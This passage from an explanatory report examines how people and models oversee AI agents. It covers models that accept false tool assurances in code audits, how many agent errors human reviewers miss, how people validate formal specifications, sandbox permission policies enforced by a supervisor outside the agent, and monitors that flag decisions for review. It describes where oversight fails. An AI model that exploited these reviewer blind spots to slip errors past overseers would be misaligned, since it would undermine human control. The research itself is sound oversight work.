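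None of these percentages carries over directly to other tasks. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the correct value before the agent acts on the wrong one, only afterward, or never. An agent that checks the customer's account before sending the invoice may notice an odd fee. If no later step reads the contract again, even a careful agent may have nothing to compare the $60 with.

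### Why a reassuring result gets less scrutiny

Whether a model checks a tool's result also depends on the result's content. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in *Trusting the Tool* with models that audit code for security flaws. The models received notes from a *static analyzer*, a program that examines code without running it. The notes listed risky operations, such as reading from a position in memory, and the safety checks the analyzer had found and those that were missing.

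The study ran 16,572 audits using 11 model configurations from four vendors. The audits covered 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and its repaired version. The researchers kept the code the same and changed only the notes. Some audits had no notes, and some had true ones. Others had a *false assurance*, a note that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, or a *false alarm*, a note that a repaired function still lacked the check. A model could disprove either kind by reading the function. For example, the line cited as a safety check in one false assurance only returned an error code.

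Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.07. When given false assurances, deepseek-chat detected 64% of vulnerable functions, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. Four of seven other models also had significant drops, of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

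The written answers support this explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. So it could recognize most false assurances but usually didn't check them. Qwen-plus, by contrast, disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms, and the false assurances didn't mislead it in the first sample.

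Liu and Gao tried several remedies. The table shows how often the models detected vulnerable functions despite false assurances, before and after two of those remedies.

| Remedy | Model and sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | deepseek-chat, first sample | 64% | 82% |
| The same | deepseek-chat, new sample | 38% | 45% (not significant) |
| Check each note in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | deepseek-chat, 300 unseen pairs | 54% | 66% (p = 0.002) |
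| The same | qwen-plus, same pairs | 78% | 84% (not significant) |

Rewording the notes seemed to work well until the researchers tested it on new functions. The separate call held up better for deepseek-chat, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large, and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, though that drop could be chance. Removing all assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection by 10 points when the notes were true, so it wasn't a good alternative.

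The size of the harm also varied between samples. On the 300 unseen pairs, false assurances lowered detection by 6 points for deepseek-chat, which wasn't significant, and by 11 points for qwen-plus. Pooling the samples gives a drop of about 8 points for each model. The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, so errors from real analyzers might be harder or easier to recognize.

This study's result is relevant to verified components, although the study didn't test them. A solver with a proved checker can correctly report that a safeguard holds for a formula that misstates the company's policy. That report then serves as an assurance in the next step, and its certificate gives the model even less reason to check again. Liu and Gao recommend verifying a tool's guarantees before a model relies on them. When a proof already covers the computation, the separate verification call should compare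 the formal input with the original text.

### A bound for the whole pipeline

Instead of checking each result, a developer could try to prove that small errors can't grow. Koomullil proposes this for a *pipeline*, a fixed sequence of steps in which each one uses the output of the last. Each step i has two numbers. Its *margin*, m_i, is how much its input can change without changing its decision. Its *gain*, g_i, is the most by which it can multiply a change within that margin. The decisions at every step stay the same if the change at the start is smaller than

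B = the smallest of m_1, m_2/g_1, m_3/(g_1 × g_2), and so on.

For example, three steps might have margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2, where the first step can double a change and the second can triple it. The three terms are 0.5, 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 1.2/6 = 0.2, so B is 0.2. A change just under 0.2 can grow to just under 0.4 at the second step and just under 1.2 at the third, which is within the margins of both steps.

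A step that makes a yes-or-no decision has a gain of zero, meaning that a change too small to alter the decision does not reach the next step. Koomullil concludes that pipelines with firm decisions are more stable than long chains of steps that each pass on a slightly altered number. But if a change is large enough to reverse the decision, the next step receives a completely wrong answer.

The bound therefore covers stability, not correctness. If the model reads the contract's rate as yearly, a stable pipeline will return the same wrong answer, $60, for every slight rewording of the contract. The bound would help with that error only if the wrong reading were within distance B of the right one, but the two rates differ by a factor of 12.

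For text, even measuring the distance is difficult. Koomullil uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text, and tests whether changing a text's meaning moves these numbers further than rewording it does. It did for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries chosen to be difficult. So in a short request, changing "month" to "year" might move the numbers less than a harmless rewording does. No limit on distance could then allow the rewording and exclude the error.

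Parts of the argument also lack a machine-checked proof. Lean has accepted the theorem for two steps. For longer pipelines, Koomullil gives a written proof that extends the two-step result one step at a time, but Lean hasn't checked it. The bound also inherits whatever the certificates for the individual steps assume. Across all of Koomullil's certificates, five assumptions about models, people or sampling remain unproved:

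- the listed rewordings really preserve or change the meaning, as labeled;
- a model correctly judges whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim;
- the list of claims taken from an answer captures the whole answer;
- the confidence assigned to each reasoning step isn't too high;
- repeated samples from a model are independent.

Koomullil doesn't expect mathematics to settle whether these assumptions hold and asks instead for test data, such as expert labels updated every month or quarter. The calculator in the late-fee example couldn't check whether the model had understood the text, and the assumptions concern much the same thing.

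A company can limit the spread of larger errors by placing checkpoints like those of Mandl and colleagues between stages. An error that the check catches goes no further, but later stages will use one it misses as if it were correct. For the late fee, the check should compare the rate with the contract before the agent sends the invoice. A check that only compares the invoice with the customer's balance would miss the error because both show $60.

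## Whether human reviewers have less to do

A checkpoint on the late-fee rate works only if the reviewer opens the contract. How much work a verified component saves reviewers therefore depends on how they review agents. Much of the evidence comes from software development, where people already oversee agents every day.

### How developers oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers began overseeing the agent before it did anything. They restricted what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to test. They could watch the agent while it worked, but rarely did. In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing the result afterward.

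That review was laborious because developers found it harder to understand code they hadn't written, and whenever the agent fixed one thing, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Many took shortcuts. They treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

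A developer who accepts passing tests as proof has already stopped reading the code, so a formal proof would give this person much better evidence but save hardly any time. Another developer in the study read and approved every line, partly because colleagues make decisions that depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. A formal proof wouldn't provide that knowledge, so this developer would still have a reason to read the code.

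The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now take on much longer ones, so reading every line has probably become less common.

### How many errors people find

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors reviewers miss, which interviews can't show. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web, runs code and handles files while showing the user a log of its steps and screenshots.

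In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could correct the agent at any time. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium attempts. The most common problem in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. A verified calculator wouldn't have helped, because it would have used the estimated price.

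The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and for some tasks "insufficient information" also counted as a right response.

| Display | Right when the agent was wrong | Right when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
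| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the worst result.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's log and compared this display with the original one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages the study reports.

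| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

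The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original display. With the new display, participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster, though with so few cases this could be chance. They were also more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green check mark. They suggest that these marks may have contributed to the false confidence.

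All three studies tested displays of an agent's activity, not verified components, so they can't show how much time a verified component would save. But they do show where reviewers' attention went. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants mentioned checking parts that had a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and participants often missed errors elsewhere. With a verified calculator, reviewers wouldn't need to check the arithmetic and could spend that time on the agent's sources and assumptions, or they might finish sooner and miss the same errors.

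### Reading the specification instead of the code

One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study went further, saying that people could treat the code as a "complete black box" if they could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designers wanted. Formal verification offers a stronger version of this, in which people read only the specification and a checker verifies the rest, as in Philipp's project. But this reduction in review depends on people noticing when a specification is wrong.

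Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on this. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which describes how quantities change over time. For example,

G[0,20] (distance > 1)

means that a player's distance from an opponent is always greater than 1 between times 0 and 20. Replacing G with F would mean that this is true at least once in that period.

Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. Suppose a specification requires the player to avoid opponents until reaching the flag and then to return home, but not to avoid them on the way back. Some plans that meet it win, but others run into an opponent, so the specification is invalid.

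Participants could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" or "invalid because blue can lose". They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. For an overseer, accepting an invalid specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because a specification that permits a harmful action passes review.

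Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who knew the field. Siu and colleagues don't report an average score for each group. Those 13 people were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the symbols into English didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although people preferred it, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole problem.

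Earlier studies summarized by Siu and colleagues had more encouraging results with trained people. Students in a specification course correctly interpreted the symbols of a language called Z 89% of the time and logical implications 79% of the time. Accuracy fell to 63% for operations that the specification left incomplete. In another study of Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Notation sometimes matters too. In *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), 25 students and researchers read diagrams of attacks and countermeasures and averaged 0.78 out of 1 for understanding. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly with the 45%.

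The capture-the-flag result may understate how well people do in real reviews. The game was new to everyone, and formal-methods experts rarely check specifications by hand. Participants also had to answer a harder question than whether a formula matches a sentence. A billing manager could probably tell that "if there is a fee, there was a reminder" matches the contract, but deciding whether 50 such rules together prevent every wrongful fee is much closer to the task participants failed.

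### Explanations and ratings

Some researchers try to make specifications easier to review by adding explanations. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has a model explain which phrase of the original requirement each part of a formula represents. If the explanation is accurate, it could help a reviewer find a phrase that the formula leaves out.

In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners, mostly software developers, rated requirements derived from regulations before and after reading plain-language explanations. Their average self-rated understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and their confidence in acting on the requirements from 2.44 to 3.42. Some also felt less need to consult the original regulation. That saves time, but if the model misread the regulation, its explanation may repeat the mistake convincingly, and the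 reviewer would need the original text to find it.

Quality ratings have a similar weakness, because they don't reveal omissions that the raters overlooked. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference versions. This is a good sign, but the students in Siu's summary show that trained readers can miss what a specification leaves out.

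Tests give stronger evidence of whether a specification is correct. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students received programs with missing specifications, along with tests that would pass only if the specifications were correct. After six weeks' experience with the verification language, they completed 18 of 21 tasks with AI assistance. Cases with known results could similarly help reviewers check specifications.

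Corrections to a specification also need review. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits meant to make a specification match existing code and found that five introduced incorrect claims.

Reviewers therefore save the most work by reading the specification instead of the code when the specification is short, the program is long, and they know the subject well. For example, anybody who knows the formula for simple interest can check a specification of it. When a specification runs to thousands of lines, skipping the code still saves reading, but an overseer can't assume that the reviewer will catch the errors that remain in the specification.

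### Checking a value beside its source

For the late fee, the reviewer's main task is simpler than validating a specification. The screen can show the calculator's input, "1.5% per month", beside the contract sentence it came from. The reviewer only has to compare a number and a unit, not imagine every plan that a formula permits.

*VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) cites SymGen, an existing tool that speeds up checking by showing source evidence alongside a model's output. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants also found highlighted passages useful, including one who had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded page without them.

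The display can mislead reviewers because it shows only the passage the model used. Suppose another clause says that interest starts one month after the due date. The correct fee would then be 12,000 × 0.015 × 3 = $540. A reviewer who sees the amount, the monthly rate and the due date highlighted could confirm all three and still approve the incorrect $720. In the second study, participants similarly sometimes accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence for it.

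So this kind of display can shorten the 1-minute comparison in the earlier illustration, but it can't safely replace the 3 minutes of reading unless a reviewer has already searched the whole contract for exceptions.

### Permission requests

Agents also interrupt people to ask for permission, for example to open a file, contact a website or change a record. The person decides whether the action may run, which is a different question from whether its content is right. Many requests are nearly identical. An agent processing 200 invoices may ask 200 times to read the same database. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approvals can lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent.

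NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in isolated environments, replaces many of these approvals with a written policy. The policy states which files, programs and network addresses the agent may use. A separate program, the supervisor, runs outside the agent's workload, where the agent can't change it, and checks outgoing requests against the policy. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can allow an agent to read through a web interface but not write through it. If the policy blocks something the agent needs, the agent can propose a change, but a person makes the final decision.

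People can easily misjudge what a policy permits because its rules interact. *Policy Prover*, a guide to OpenShell's tool for checking policies, gives the example of a read-only file system that contains a writable folder. Another example is a list of permitted addresses that becomes too permissive because one rule covers a wide range of network ports.

The tool translates the policy into constraints for the solver Z3 and searches for a permitted action that would be dangerous. For a billing agent, the search might look for a request that meets all of these conditions:

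the policy permits it, and it writes data, and its target is the contract archive.

If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the policy permits no request that could change the archive. This result covers every combination of program, file and address, which no person could check by approving requests one at a time. If Z3 returns "satisfiable", it can give an example of a permitted request that could change the archive, and the reviewer can decide whether to tighten the policy.

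The table shows how this could divide the work for the billing agent.

| Situation | What software can settle | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads another invoice | The policy already allows it, so the request runs | Whether the agent should have access to all invoices |
| The agent asks for a new permission | Exactly what the change would let it do | Whether the task justifies the change |
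| The company wants to protect its contracts | Whether any permitted request could alter the archive | Which records need protection, and from what |
| The agent sends a late-fee invoice | Whether it may send invoices to this customer | Whether the fee is right |

Permissions suit a solver better than contracts do because the policy is already in a formal language, so no model has to interpret it. The result still depends on the tool and the supervisor treating the rules the same way. Somebody must also think of the dangerous cases to check, because a proof that the agent can't alter the archive doesn't show that it can't email the archive to an outsider.

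The time saved depends on how carefully people were reading the requests. Suppose that 190 of an agent's 200 weekly requests are to read the same database. If a person spends 15 seconds reading each one, a rule that allows them automatically saves about 48 minutes a week. If the person approves each one in 2 seconds without reading it, the rule saves about 6 minutes. The second person might still gain more in safety, because the other ten requests would no longer be mixed in with 190 routine ones.

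### Fewer decisions or different work

Supporters of these designs hope that people will make fewer but more important decisions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models as monitors that pick out the decisions a user should check and show the evidence for each. To test the monitors, the researchers made 500 changes to software that altered its documented behavior but still passed every existing test. A developer who relied on those tests alone would miss all of these changes. In one example, a program that should score only exact matches starts to accept answers with a similar meaning.

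Monitors aren't yet reliable enough to decide what people can skip. On real coding sessions, where the monitor had to identify a decision that the user later objected to, the best of eight models scored about 0.52 out of 1. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* gives a rough idea of the trade-off between reading less and missing faults. Professional analysts reviewed 872 written requirements and flagged 43 as faulty. Automated test questions pointed to 407, including 33 of those 43. A reviewer who read only the 407 would skip more than half of the requirements but miss ten that the analysts had flagged. The analysts' review wasn't exhaustive, so the true number of missed faults could be higher. By the definition of oversight burden, this counts as a reduction only if the company can accept the additional risk.

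In Nguyen and colleagues' work, an agent learns rules from practice tasks, and experts correct these rules once, before it starts real work. The rules then stay fixed, like a late-fee program that people check once and reuse.

Shi and DiFranzo take the opposite view of the total workload, arguing that when people stop watching each step, the work of verification "does not disappear" but moves elsewhere. Somebody has to define the agent's permissions, keep usable records, decide where the agent must stop, and repair the damage when it goes wrong. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 40 clearly described how the agent's tool use is controlled, and 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only six clearly described where checkpoints go, two how to recover from a wrong action, and one how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents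 that were rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, the published designs offer much more help with seeing what an agent did than with fixing it.

In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about tests. When an AI writes both the code and the tests, developers have to check whether the tests capture what they wanted, which the paper calls "a lateral shift, not reduction" in mental effort. But it acknowledges that tests can save repeated checking if people encode their requirements once and reuse them.

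Building the component takes work too. The trading firm Jane Street cites seL4, an operating system kernel that took 25 person-years to verify, or about half a person-day for each of its 8,700 lines of code. AI has since greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, so this figure mainly shows why verified components used to be rare. The time spent on exceptions may fall more slowly. Suppose 5% of invoices don't fit the late-fee calculator's input, perhaps because the rate changed during the overdue period, and each takes an additional 20 minutes to sort out. This adds an average of 1 minute per invoice, a quarter of the 4 minutes the calculator was supposed to save.

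Like the other side, Shi and DiFranzo want people to concentrate on actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. The two sides disagree about whether the total effort falls, which depends largely on how often a company can reuse each rule and component, as in the break-even calculation. The first position, that it falls, is probably right for thousands of invoices under one contract, while the second is more plausible for an agent that gets a new kind of request every day.

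The total can also mislead because different people do the new work. The calculator saves a billing clerk's time, but an engineer has to maintain it and a lawyer may have to interpret unusual clauses. If a wrong fee gets past all of them, the customer has to notice it and complain. A company that counts only its clerks' hours would record a saving however much work the others had to do.

### What a "verified" label might do

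A common worry is that people will be less careful when they see the word "verified". The evidence is suggestive but indirect. In one study, check marks may have made participants more confident in wrong answers. In another, explanations made practitioners feel less need to read the original regulation. Liu and Gao found that models can also scrutinize reassuring tool results less than alarming ones. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies showed people the same result with and without a "verified" label.

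More precise labels may reduce the risk. Someone reviewing a late fee who sees "Arithmetic verified; contract terms not checked" knows to check the contract terms, while someone who sees "Late fee verified" might think there is nothing left to do. However, busy reviewers may not read the longer label.

More importantly, none of these experiments measured reviewers' time and missed errors for the same agent with and without a verified component. The 4 minutes that the calculator saves per late fee are therefore an assumption. A trial could test this directly by randomly assigning reviewers to an agent that does its own arithmetic, one that uses a verified calculator, or one that uses the same calculator with a "verified" label. The researchers would insert errors into the contract terms, the calculations (where the calculator doesn't prevent them) and the reports, then record how long reviewers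 took and which errors they missed.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. By a standard calculation that treats each error as independent, it would need about 200 inserted errors per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing reviewers who catch 90% of errors from those who catch 80%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study had 24 wrong answers for each display.
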